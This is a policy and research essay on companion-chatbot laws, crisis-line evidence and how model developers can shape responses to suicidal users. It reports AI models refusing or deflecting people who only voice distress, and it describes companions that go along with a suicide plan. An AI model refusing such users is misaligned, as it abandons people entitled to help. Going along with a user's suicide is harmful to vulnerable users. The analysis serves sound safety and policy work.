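MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. It reports that all of them require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis resources. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to threats against others. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

Idaho's law, which applies from July 2027 according to WashU Law, defines an operator as a person who makes a "conversational AI service" available to the public. It excludes app stores and search engines that merely provide access to one, which suggests that lawmakers thought "makes available" might otherwise cover a shop that only lists an app. California, Oregon and Washington have no such exclusion, which gives a family a modest argument against a distributor there. A model hub is neither an app store nor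 a search engine, so it could not rely on Idaho's exclusion and would have to argue that a file for download isn't a service.

A version of Iowa's SF 2417 published by the state legislature covers only a person who "develops and makes" a conversational service available. That would leave out both a hub that develops nothing and the developer of a base model that other people turned into a companion.

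### Adam's Law and California's other 2026 bills

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, California's main follow-up to SB 243, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bill was named Adam's Law after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". The definition no longer includes the word "platform", which removes the volunteers' best defence. The base developer, the fine-tuner and the hub would have to argue instead that a model file isn't yet a chatbot.

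The law protects people under 18, but it could change Martin's companion even though he is 41. An operator must either determine each user's age, mainly from a signal supplied by the operating system or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. If the volunteers ignored the age signal, any version they released after July 2027 would have to limit Martin to one hour per session and two hours a day, and take reasonable measures against simulating romantic interest in him. If their program read the signal and identified him as an adult, these rules would not apply to him, but SB 243's crisis protocol still would.

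For a child at credible and imminent risk of suicide, the operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach the 988 line or a similar service, or do both. The text allows an operator to choose only the direct connection, although Lecher describes the requirement as a duty to alert parents. This choice matters for local companions because a phone app that runs its model on the device has no linked accounts but can have a button that dials 988.

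From July 2027, operators must also assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures against those risks before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. A court hearing a negligence claim would expect much the same of the volunteers even without this requirement. The volunteers would avoid the independent audits until at least 2032, because operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can sue, and prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one.

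Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, such as the reminder every three hours to take a break. If the deletion takes effect in January 2027, as is usual for California laws, there appears to be a six-month gap before the stronger rules replace them.

Two other bills matter less here. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that a parallel children's bill passed the Assembly in May and a Senate committee in August. Its two authors also worked on SB 1119, which became law either before the children's bill or in its place. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* analyses a proposal on sexual content for minors, which would not affect a suicidal adult.

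### Bills in Congress

Two bills in the US Senate would reach further up the supply chain than any of these state laws. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. It would treat someone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, so Martin's fine-tuner could be liable in the same way as the company that made the original model.

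The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also make it a crime to design, develop or make available a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide. Martin's fine-tuner never tested whether the model did this, and prosecutors would struggle to prove recklessness from ignorance alone. Neither bill had become law by mid-2026, when MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled.

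### The European Union's AI Act

If Martin lived in Germany, the EU's AI Act would apply instead of the state laws, and it doesn't require anyone to have a suicide protocol. The Act imposes different duties on providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems. According to its preamble, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The base developer would want an American judge to make the same distinction.

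The EU's AI Act exempts companies that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from preparing the technical documentation it requires of other developers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if the company charges for the model or restricts who may use it, or if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and none of them concerns how a model answers someone in crisis.

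Fine-tuners can become providers of a general-purpose model themselves, but hobbyists almost never will. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the modifier has to use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of romantic dialogue takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷, which is 500,000 times too little. Yet that small amount of training may be enough to remove the original model's crisis response. Computing is a convenient measure of how much someone has added to a model, but a poor one of how much safety they have taken away.

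The volunteers' program is a system under the Act, which exempts most systems released under free and open-source licences. High-risk systems are not exempt, and the ban on manipulation and the transparency rules still apply to open-source systems. Since 2 August 2026 a provider has had to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, as it was to Martin, who installed the model himself. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It does not change the date for this disclosure rule.

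The ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, comes closer to Martin's situation. It covers systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, in ways that distort someone's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Severe depression might count as a disability, but loneliness alone probably would not. The ban could plausibly cover a companion designed to make users feel guilty for leaving. It is less likely to cover a character that drifts into treating suicide as part of a love story, because nobody planned it and the family would have to show that the technique was purposeful or that the system exploited a listed vulnerability.

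The volunteers may fall outside these rules. The Act's definitions of placing a product on the market refer to commercial activity, even if the product is free, and the volunteers earn nothing. Martin has no duties under the Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The new product directive gives people another way to seek compensation, but mainly from businesses.

### A general duty or a list of steps?

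Some lawmakers have wanted companion laws to impose something closer to a general duty of care. According to bill digests collected by CalMatters, an earlier version of Adam's Law would have required operators to ensure that a companion posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. Legislators removed that duty before the final vote. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, which would have prohibited offering minors a companion foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things.

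A general duty can cover failures that nobody thought to list. Under SB 243, volunteers who maintained a reasonable protocol might comply even if the character responded terribly to Martin, because the statute doesn't require the protocol to succeed. Under a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, it would also matter whether anyone had tested the character in a long role-play.

Opponents of general duties argue that small makers can't tell in advance what those duties require. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) asks for objective, testable requirements tied to concrete product features, and warns that vague ones make compliance "a guessing game". This is a good argument in the volunteers' case, because they have no lawyer and could follow an instruction to display a crisis number much more easily than one to be reasonable.

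Detailed rules also attract objections. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an early version of the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) says the coalition considered the bill's obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome, and that the American Innovators Network separately warned of disproportionate costs for startups. Children Now and Encode supported the bill but wanted it stronger.

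Extending either kind of duty to open-weight developers raises an objection from 2024, when the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others warned that SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks from large models, would discourage open releases. Newsom vetoed the bill. The objection is persuasive for duties that continue after release. No developer can count referrals or switch off a chatbot on strangers' computers, so a law that required this would in effect forbid publishing the weights. The objection is much less persuasive for a duty to test, before release, how the model responds to a suicidal user, because a company does that once per model, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

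New York's wording is probably the best starting point for regulating the people who assemble the companion. It requires the product to contain a protocol, which volunteers can build and a court can check from the downloaded file. Lawmakers could then exempt offline programs from referral counts, which measure the activity of hosted services and would otherwise push makers of private companions to collect data. The same file could include the further response that Oregon requires when a user stays at risk.

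### Which law covers whom

The table assumes that Martin lives in each place in turn, the relevant law is in force, and the hub hosted only the model file. "Arguable" means that the law's wording could support a serious claim, even if the defendant would probably win.

| Law | Deciding words | Base developer | Fine-tuner | Volunteers | Hub | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Makes a "companion chatbot platform" available | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
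| California, Adam's Law | Makes a "companion chatbot" available | Arguable | Arguable | Covered, for children and users of unknown age | Arguable | Not covered |
| New York | "Operate for or provide" a companion | Not covered | Arguable | Covered, if the companion meets the definition | Arguable | Not covered |
| Oregon | "Application"; "designed to simulate" a relationship | Not covered | Arguable | Covered, if the character also remembers and asks unprompted questions | Arguable | Not covered |
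| Washington | "Makes available or controls access" | Arguable | Arguable | Covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Idaho | Makes a "service" available to the public | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, model rules | Provider of a "general-purpose AI model" | Covered, with lighter duties if the licence is free and open | Not covered, below a third of the original computing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
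| EU AI Act, transparency and manipulation rules | AI "system"; "commercial activity" | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |

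## Choosing a response: what crisis lines and brief interventions achieve

The state companion-chatbot laws share one duty, to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service. That duty is worth imposing only if crisis services help and referrals lead people to use them. A companion could also do things that most of the laws don't mention, such as helping the user write a safety plan or urging them to phone a relative, and some of these don't require an internet connection.

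### What happens on a crisis call

In the United States most referrals lead to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres that had a ten-digit number until July 2022. Paid staff and volunteers answer the calls, and few are clinicians. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) found that only 15 per cent of the helpers studied held a mental health licence.

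A counsellor begins by listening and tries to make the caller feel comfortable and less alone, then asks directly about suicide. Under the Lifeline's risk assessment standards, which Joiner, Knudson and colleagues (2007) describe, the counsellor looks for a desire to die, an intention to act and the capability to act, and for "buffers" such as close ties to other people. Many callers have only the desire, which doesn't by itself signal immediate danger. When all three are present, buffers may make no difference. Martin has stated an intention, a plan and a day, so a counsellor would probably judge him to be in serious danger even though he has a sister who would come.

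The counsellor and the caller then work out how the caller can stay safe, perhaps by asking someone to come over or putting dangerous items out of reach. The counsellor may also arrange to ring back. About two-thirds of helpers in the 2016 study made safety-check calls within 48 hours. Under Lifeline policy, counsellors should use the least invasive step that will keep the caller alive and involve emergency services only as a last resort.

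Real calls don't always go like this. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a project in which researchers listened silently to 1,431 American calls in 2003 and 2004. Helpers failed to ask half of the callers about suicidal thoughts, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead with suicide. Standards seem to have improved since. When researchers monitored Californian hotlines in 2014, helpers at Lifeline centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77 per cent of calls, compared with 52 per cent at other centres. But human helpers still don't always respond well, so it would be unfair to compare chatbots with a crisis line that never makes mistakes.

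### What changes during and after a call

Between March 2003 and July 2004, counsellors at eight American centres asked 1,085 suicidal callers the same short set of questions near the start of the call and at the end. Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and colleagues reported the results in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007). More than half of the callers had a suicide plan when they rang, so many were at real risk. Callers became significantly less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease over the following weeks.

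*Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) reports less encouraging figures from the same project. Interviewers spoke again to 380 of the callers, usually two or three weeks later. Of them, 43 per cent had had suicidal thoughts since the call, 7 per cent had made plans and 3 per cent had attempted suicide.

The project had no comparison group, so the improvement is hard to interpret. People tend to ring when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few weeks later without any help. Counsellors also left some of the highest-risk callers out of the assessment, and the callers who agreed to a second interview had been at lower risk than those who didn't. Even so, a caller's intent to die at the end of the call predicted later suicidality better than anything else the researchers measured, so a person or program handling such a conversation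 should ask about intent again before it ends.

Researchers can randomise the training that crisis line counsellors receive, although they can't ethically leave half of the calls unanswered for comparison. In a trial that Gould and colleagues published in 2013, Lifeline centres received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) in a random order. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls and rated how callers changed. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, the odds that a caller became less suicidal were 1.74 times as high with a counsellor who had taken the course. If half of callers became less suicidal with a counsellor without the training (an invented figure), about 64 per cent would with a counsellor trained in ASIST.

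Trained counsellors more often explored the caller's reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying. They were no more likely to ask about plans or past attempts, and SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* reports that they didn't show more empathy. The trial compared better calls with ordinary calls, so it can't show that a call is better than no call. It is still good evidence that what the helper says matters. That probably applies to a program's words too, though how well models perform is a separate question.

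The most favourable figures come from Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. They interviewed 437 adults, on average 13 days after a suicidal call to one of 12 centres. Nearly 98 per cent said the call had helped, and 88 per cent said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. About 41 per cent had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

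The figure of 88 per cent probably overstates how many people a call keeps alive. Counsellors decided whom to invite and did not approach callers who needed emergency services. About a quarter of the callers said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts, yet only a tenth said that the question about being stopped didn't apply to them. Some people seem to have used the question to express gratitude, which is still evidence in the line's favour but doesn't show that a suicide was prevented.

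Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies, only two of them randomised, and rated 80 per cent at high risk of bias. They concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking, but still supported continuing and expanding crisis lines. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 studies of crisis lines and other easily accessible help, including some from the earlier review. Telephone and text services consistently reduced distress or suicidal thoughts, mostly in the short term. The exception was a moderated online forum where suicidal people talked to one another. Of its users who answered a survey, 35 per cent felt better afterwards, 12 per cent felt worse and the rest reported no change. Sympathetic company alone may therefore help less than a conversation with someone who knows what to ask.

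### Why few studies can show prevented deaths

Even among suicidal callers, death by suicide is rare enough that a trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 suicidal callers would die within a year without a call, and that a call reduced this by a quarter. Both numbers are invented. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

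where p₁ and p₂ are the risks of death without and with the call. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With p₁ = 0.002 and p₂ = 0.0015, each group would need about 110,000 people. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 in 2025.

Crisis lines also let people stay anonymous, so researchers often can't find out what happened to callers. In one Quebec study of 1,206 calls, researchers learned the outcome a week later for fewer than 9 per cent. The callers they can't follow up may be those in most danger. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a Chinese study of 2,000 young people, reports that callers whom researchers couldn't reach were more likely to have had high suicidal intent. Of those reached, 16.8 per cent had attempted suicide or otherwise acted on suicidal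 intent within 12 months.

Researchers in Hong Kong avoided the problem of lost callers by matching the identity cards of older people who had used a helpline to coroners' records. Hoffberg and colleagues rated this as the only study in their review with a low risk of bias. The suicide rate was 2.6 times as high among helpline users as among older people in general. This doesn't mean the helpline harmed them, because people use a helpline when they are struggling, and a simple comparison with everyone else will make even a good service look dangerous. Comparing suicide rates among companion users and non-users has the same problem.

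### Youth suicide after the launch of 988

Other research looks at deaths across a whole country when its crisis line changes. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study by Vishal Patel and colleagues, who used death records going back to 1999. They projected how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued. They found 35,529 deaths, 4,372 (11 per cent) fewer than the 39,901 they had projected.

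Several checks are consistent with 988 having helped. The fall was only 4.5 per cent among people aged 65 and over, who use the line less. Cancer deaths didn't change significantly, which suggests the method doesn't produce a fall in whatever it measures. There was no similar decline among young people in England, which made no comparable change to its crisis lines.

There are also reasons to doubt the effect. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that it looked slight across all ages and became clear only when the researchers separated out younger people. They had a good reason to look at a group that uses the line more, but searching through age groups makes a chance result more likely. The effect also depends on a projection of how many deaths to expect. The suicide rate in this age group had risen from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly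 18 in 2022, and if that rise was about to level off anyway, the projection was too high.

The comparison between states is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the ten states where calls grew most, they rose by 146 per cent, and youth suicides were 18.2 per cent below projection. In the ten where calls grew least, they rose by only 24 per cent, but suicides were still 10.6 per cent below projection. If extra calls explained most of the national decline, suicides in the second group should have been much closer to projection. The national figure of 11 per cent also suggests that the other thirty states did no better on average than the ten with the least growth, which is odd if more calls meant fewer deaths.

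988 probably prevented some of these deaths, but fewer than 4,372. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a 1997 analysis in which David Lester combined 14 studies of suicide prevention centres and local suicide rates and found an overall preventive effect. In Shastri (2026), *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, the policy researcher Jonathan Purtle says that 988 "is not a panacea" but calls the number of lives saved "a really big deal". A referral also depends on somebody answering, and Patel and colleagues note that funding is too low to meet demand in nearly half of the states.

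### Active rescue

Active rescue means that a crisis line sends the police or an ambulance to a caller, with or without the caller's consent, though the Lifeline uses the term only when the caller hasn't agreed. For the 2016 study, helpers at eight centres filled in a form after each of 491 calls from people they thought were in imminent danger. They sent emergency services without consent on 24.6 per cent of these calls and with consent on 19.1 per cent. On 39 per cent, the danger eased enough during the call that no rescue was necessary.

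These percentages cover only the most dangerous calls. The federal agency that funds 988 has said that fewer than 2 per cent of all calls involve emergency services, so someone who rings to talk is very unlikely to have the police sent to them.

Whether a caller is sent a rescue without consent may depend partly on who answers. Hoffberg and colleagues report that in the 2016 study, the odds of such a rescue were more than twice as high with volunteers as with paid staff, and that helpers who worked longer hours used it less. Volunteers may have taken different kinds of calls, but the pattern suggests that more experienced helpers could have avoided some of these rescues.

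Very little is known about how people feel after an active rescue. The 2025 interviews, which found high satisfaction, left out everyone who had needed emergency services. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide for the Partnership on AI, drew on consultations with clinicians, AI companies and people who had been suicidal. Some of those consulted described rescue as fraught, especially for minorities at greater risk of police violence, and some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in hospital. These accounts matter, but they can't show how common such experiences are or how many people are glad they were rescued.

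The case for rescue is strongest when someone has already harmed themselves or can no longer respond. A suicidal crisis often passes, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so overriding someone's wishes for one night may let them live for many more years. Crisis lines have also started too few rescues in the past. In the 2003–04 project, centres began a rescue in only 38 per cent of cases where the caller had attempted suicide just before calling.

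Lifeline policy warns that an unnecessary rescue can be traumatic and stigmatising, and may deter people from seeking help again. Others who hear about it may never ring, including many who would never have needed a rescue. Nobody appears to have measured how large that effect is.

Crisis lines are probably right to keep rescue as a last resort. A law requiring hosted chatbots to call the police whenever a user mentioned suicide would go much further, and would apply to people who hadn't chosen to contact a crisis service. An offline companion can't send anyone. This is a grave limitation for a user who has already acted on suicidal thoughts, but less serious for a user like Martin, who may still agree to call someone.

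### Safety plans

A safety plan starts with the signs a person can use to recognize that a crisis is coming. It then lists things he can do alone to get through it, people and places that might distract him, people he can ask for help, and professionals or crisis lines. A crisis line is only one entry in the plan, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. The plan also includes ways to make his surroundings safer. He writes it with someone's help, in his own words, and keeps it where he can find it.

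The best-known test of safety planning with follow-up calls is *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (2018), by Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues. They studied suicidal patients who had gone home from the emergency departments of nine American veterans' hospitals. At five hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and telephoned at least twice afterwards. The other four gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.0 per cent of the 1,186 patients with plans showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3 per cent of the 454 others. If the plans and calls caused the difference, they prevented suicidal behaviour in about one in 44 of the patients who received them.

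The study didn't assign hospitals at random, so those that offered plans may have differed in other ways. It also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the telephone calls. This matters here because an offline program can help write a plan but can't provide a person to call the next day.

Callers' own reports give some separate evidence that making a plan helps. In the 2025 interviews, 73 per cent of callers who had made a plan for a future crisis said the call had done "a lot" to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those without one. But counsellors may find it easier to make plans with callers who are already calmer, which could explain the difference.

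The program could remind the user to look at his plan the next day, but this would probably be a poor replacement for a follow-up call from a person, and even those calls have had mixed results. In *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 550 suicidal callers whom counsellors had rung back. About 80 per cent of those interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. But *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* describes a French trial of telephone follow-up with 605 patients that found no significant difference in further attempts or deaths.

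### Limiting access to dangerous means

Making it harder to reach something dangerous has stronger evidence behind it than anything else a companion might suggest. Spahn and colleagues left this approach out of their review because the evidence for it was already robust. The approach works largely because the most intense part of a crisis may be short, and someone who can't act during that time often doesn't look for another way.

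Most of this evidence comes from changes that governments, manufacturers and builders make for everyone. Those changes protect people whether or not they cooperate, whereas a suggestion in a chat depends on the user's agreement. In the 2016 study, callers agreed to get rid of dangerous means on only 13 per cent of the imminent-risk calls, although helpers may not have raised the subject every time. The strong evidence for the general policy therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's recommendation would work as well.

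Asking the user to distance himself from anything he might use to hurt himself still seems worth trying, because the request takes one sentence and the possible benefit is large. The program can ask in general terms whether anything like that is nearby, then suggest that he move away from it or ask someone he trusts to keep it for a while. It should never name, list or compare methods, even as examples of what to put away.

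### Contact with someone the user knows

A relative or friend can do things a program can't, such as sit with the person, take away something dangerous or drive them to hospital. In the 2016 study, callers agreed to involve someone else in keeping them safe on about a quarter of the calls. The study didn't track what happened to the callers afterwards, so it shows only that asking them to involve someone is realistic.

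A Canadian trial helped the families and friends of high-risk men who hadn't sought help themselves. Participants in its programmes later reported that the men had attempted suicide less often and were less likely to have seriously considered it. Hoffberg and colleagues doubt the results, because the researchers abandoned one part of the trial, lost many participants and made errors in the table of results. Helping family and friends is still a sound idea. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2022) notes that the main reason suicidal people don't seek help is that they don't think they need it. A sister may see the need when Martin doesn't, and she can ring 988 herself to ask what to do.

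An offline program could help a user in crisis write to someone they trust. A message like "I'm not safe on my own tonight, can you come over?" is enough, and the user can send it from their own phone. The program should ask whom the user trusts rather than assume that family is safe, since for some people a relative is part of the danger.

### A bare number or a supported handover

The easiest way to comply with most companion laws is to display a crisis number. Clinicians prefer a warm handoff, in which the person helping the patient connects them directly to the next helper. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. They also argue that a chatbot that ends the conversation after showing a number may be abandoning the user, which could itself be harmful.

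Studies of crisis line referrals to mental health services suggest why the way a caller is referred matters. In the 2003–04 project, only 35 per cent of suicidal callers with a new mental health referral had attended or booked an appointment by the time interviewers reached them. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 13,444 callers whom the American Veterans Crisis Line had referred to the veterans' health service. Within a week, 91 per cent of those who had used the service before and 71 per cent of those who hadn't came in for care. The line and the clinics belong to the same organisation, so the caller has less to arrange alone. However, the veterans differ in many other ways from the callers in the 2003–04 project, so the gap can't all be due to the handover.

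In the 2025 interviews, about half of the callers had received a mental health referral, and they fared no better than the rest on any of the three outcomes. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened and worked with them did better and were less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards, though people in a better mood may remember their counsellor more kindly. Still, the result doesn't support a rule that treats a referral as all the help a caller needs.

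None of these studies compared giving a user only a hotline number with having a chatbot help them call it, so the case for the added help relies on analogy. The analogy is fairly strong, because the added help takes little effort. The companion could tell Martin that a trained person will listen, that he can text if he doesn't want to speak, and that he needn't know what to say. It could suggest a first sentence, stay open while he rings, and ask afterwards whether he got through. If he fears that the line will send the police, it should tell him that this is rare and a last resort, without promising that it never happens.

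A supported handover can fail if it turns into another long evening of talking to the companion. Martin already talks to it instead of ringing his sister, and a warm, patient reply may make the call feel less necessary. The companion should keep bringing the conversation back to the call and not offer itself as an alternative.

### Does liability produce worse responses?

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh, a law student, argue that the threat of lawsuits will make chatbots less helpful. They reason that a company can't predict which conversations will precede a suicide, so it will protect itself in all of them. The easiest way to do that is to push the 988 hotline at the first sign of distress, or to end the conversation. Some users will feel ashamed or frustrated, particularly if they already know about the hotline and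 wanted something else. They may then stop confiding in anyone, or move to a place with less oversight.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares this with a problem from the early internet. After a court held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts partly because it moderated them, other services had a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects websites from most liability for what users post. Miers and Yeh suggest considering similar protection for chatbots, to encourage companies to improve their crisis responses.

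They are right that when a law names a hotline notice as the required step, it is tempting to take that visible, cheap step and do nothing more. They also have some evidence that longer conversations can help. In a survey of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. That is about 3 per cent of a group that had chosen to use Replika, and there was no comparison group. The survey therefore has the same weaknesses as the crisis-line studies, and its question was less direct.

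The argument is weaker as an account of the law. Neither negligence law nor SB 243 makes a company liable merely because a death followed a conversation, but Miers and Yeh write as if a company becomes liable for any conversation that someone later links to a suicide. A company that cut off a suicidal user after showing him a crisis line number might fare worse before a jury than one that followed clinical advice and failed to prevent a death. Much depends on whether judges and company lawyers agree, and nobody can be sure yet because no jury has decided such a case.

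A broad shield would also protect companies that did nothing. One reader replied to Techdirt that toys have been permanently withdrawn from shops after a single child's death. A narrower rule seems better. Courts could treat a tested response that follows clinical advice as good evidence of reasonable care, but give no such credit for merely providing a crisis line number. That would reward the effort Miers and Yeh want to encourage, without protecting companies whose companion goes along with a suicide plan.

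Their warning about displacement matters especially for local models, because a user who tires of hotline banners can switch to a model that never shows them. If the volunteers behind Martin's program made it shut down at the word "suicide", they could drive him away too, since he could remove the feature or find another program. But the volunteers have an advantage over companies that host their models. Their program can truthfully tell Martin that nobody else is reading and that it can't call the police, which may make him more willing to answer a direct question about what he intends to do.

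### Ranking the acts

The list below ranks each act by the strength of the evidence that it reduces suicidal behaviour or distress. The order in the middle of the list is a matter of judgement, because researchers have tested the acts on different people and measured different outcomes.

| Act | Strength of evidence | What an offline program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to dangerous means | Strong for changes that affect everyone; limited for advice in a conversation | Ask the user to move away from danger or have someone else keep the item; it can't check |
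| Safety plan with human follow-up | Moderate, from a large comparison that was not randomised | Help write and store the plan, but not provide the human follow-up |
| Conversation with a crisis counsellor | Moderate for short-term relief; suggestive for deaths | Prompt and prepare the user to call or text |
| Supported handover | Limited and mostly indirect | Most of it, though the user has to make the call |
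| Contact with someone the user knows | Limited | Suggest it and help write the message |
| Automatic reminder or check-in | Weak; even human follow-up has mixed results | Do it fully, if the program is running |
| Bare hotline number | Very weak as an act by itself | Do it fully |
| Active rescue | Almost no evidence about later outcomes, though it may be the only option once someone has acted | Nothing, beyond urging the user to call an ambulance |

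The best order in a conversation is different. The companion should first help Martin get away from anything dangerous, then help him call his sister or 988 while the chat stays open. If he has already harmed himself, he needs an ambulance first. A full safety plan can wait until someone is with him or the danger has eased, because working through all of it alone could delay the call.

A legal duty only to display a crisis line number requires one of the least useful things an offline companion can do. Oregon requires a further intervention based on clinical best practice, which allows more useful responses. A program can attempt most of these without sending any of the conversation to anyone.

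## What the developer of the base model can do before release

Helping Martin get away from danger and then ring his sister takes only words, which the model on his computer has to produce. The fine-tuner and the volunteers influence those words, but they start from a model that a large company has already trained to answer suicidal users in some way. The company can change that training only before release.

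### Specify more than a refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for self-harm instructions, and they should continue to do so. But it is a problem when a model also refuses to talk to someone who has only said that he wants to die. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, six of them open-weight, more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, one of the smallest, refused or deflected between 21 and 28 per cent of them, depending on where the posts came from. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused or deflected roughly 10 to 19 per cent.

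Most of the other models rarely refused, but many of their replies were poor. An AI judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief. The judge found at least one fault in 18 to 64 per cent of replies to posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, depending on the model.

The researchers then tried two ways of helping the models. When they labelled the themes in each Reddit post, such as loneliness or suicidality, four of the eight models gave more faulty replies. Llama-3.1-8B's fault rate rose from 56 to 72 per cent. But when they gave the models a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write, faults fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer who trains a model only to spot a crisis may therefore make its replies worse, so the model also has to learn how to respond.

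The same research group used a protocol of this kind in a second study. Under its crisis instructions, the model should state its concern plainly, acknowledge the person's distress, and give the emergency and crisis line numbers. It should then urge the person to contact someone who can be with them, and end by asking whether they are safe. The reply should be under about 150 words. The model must never promise confidentiality or claim to have alerted anyone.

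That study, *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), compared the protocol with a plain prompt asking for a kind and helpful reply. It ran the four open-weight models at 4-bit compression, like the file Martin downloaded. With the plain prompt, 11 to 61 per cent of replies to suicidal posts had a fault, depending on the model and the source of the posts. The protocol reduced this to 1 to 5 per cent, and 93 to 100 per cent of replies written with it gave a crisis resource. When people mentioned being immigrants, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash with the plain prompt attributed their distress to that status in up to 34 per cent of replies, although nothing else in their posts suggested it. The protocol nearly eliminated this less obvious problem too.

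These are large improvements, but the same group wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so a model that follows the protocol should do well on the list. Each test also stopped after one reply. The results show that small, compressed models can follow good instructions, but not that 95 per cent of suicidal users would get adequate help.

A developer of downloadable models would have to adapt the protocol. Its phone numbers are American, and a model running offline can't detect which country it is in. A wrong number could be worse than none, so the model should ask where the user is, give only numbers the developer has checked, and otherwise tell the user to call the local emergency number. The ban on promising confidentiality should stay, because the same weights may run on Martin's computer or on a company's server, and the model can't detect which. The volunteers' program can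 tell Martin instead that the conversation is private.

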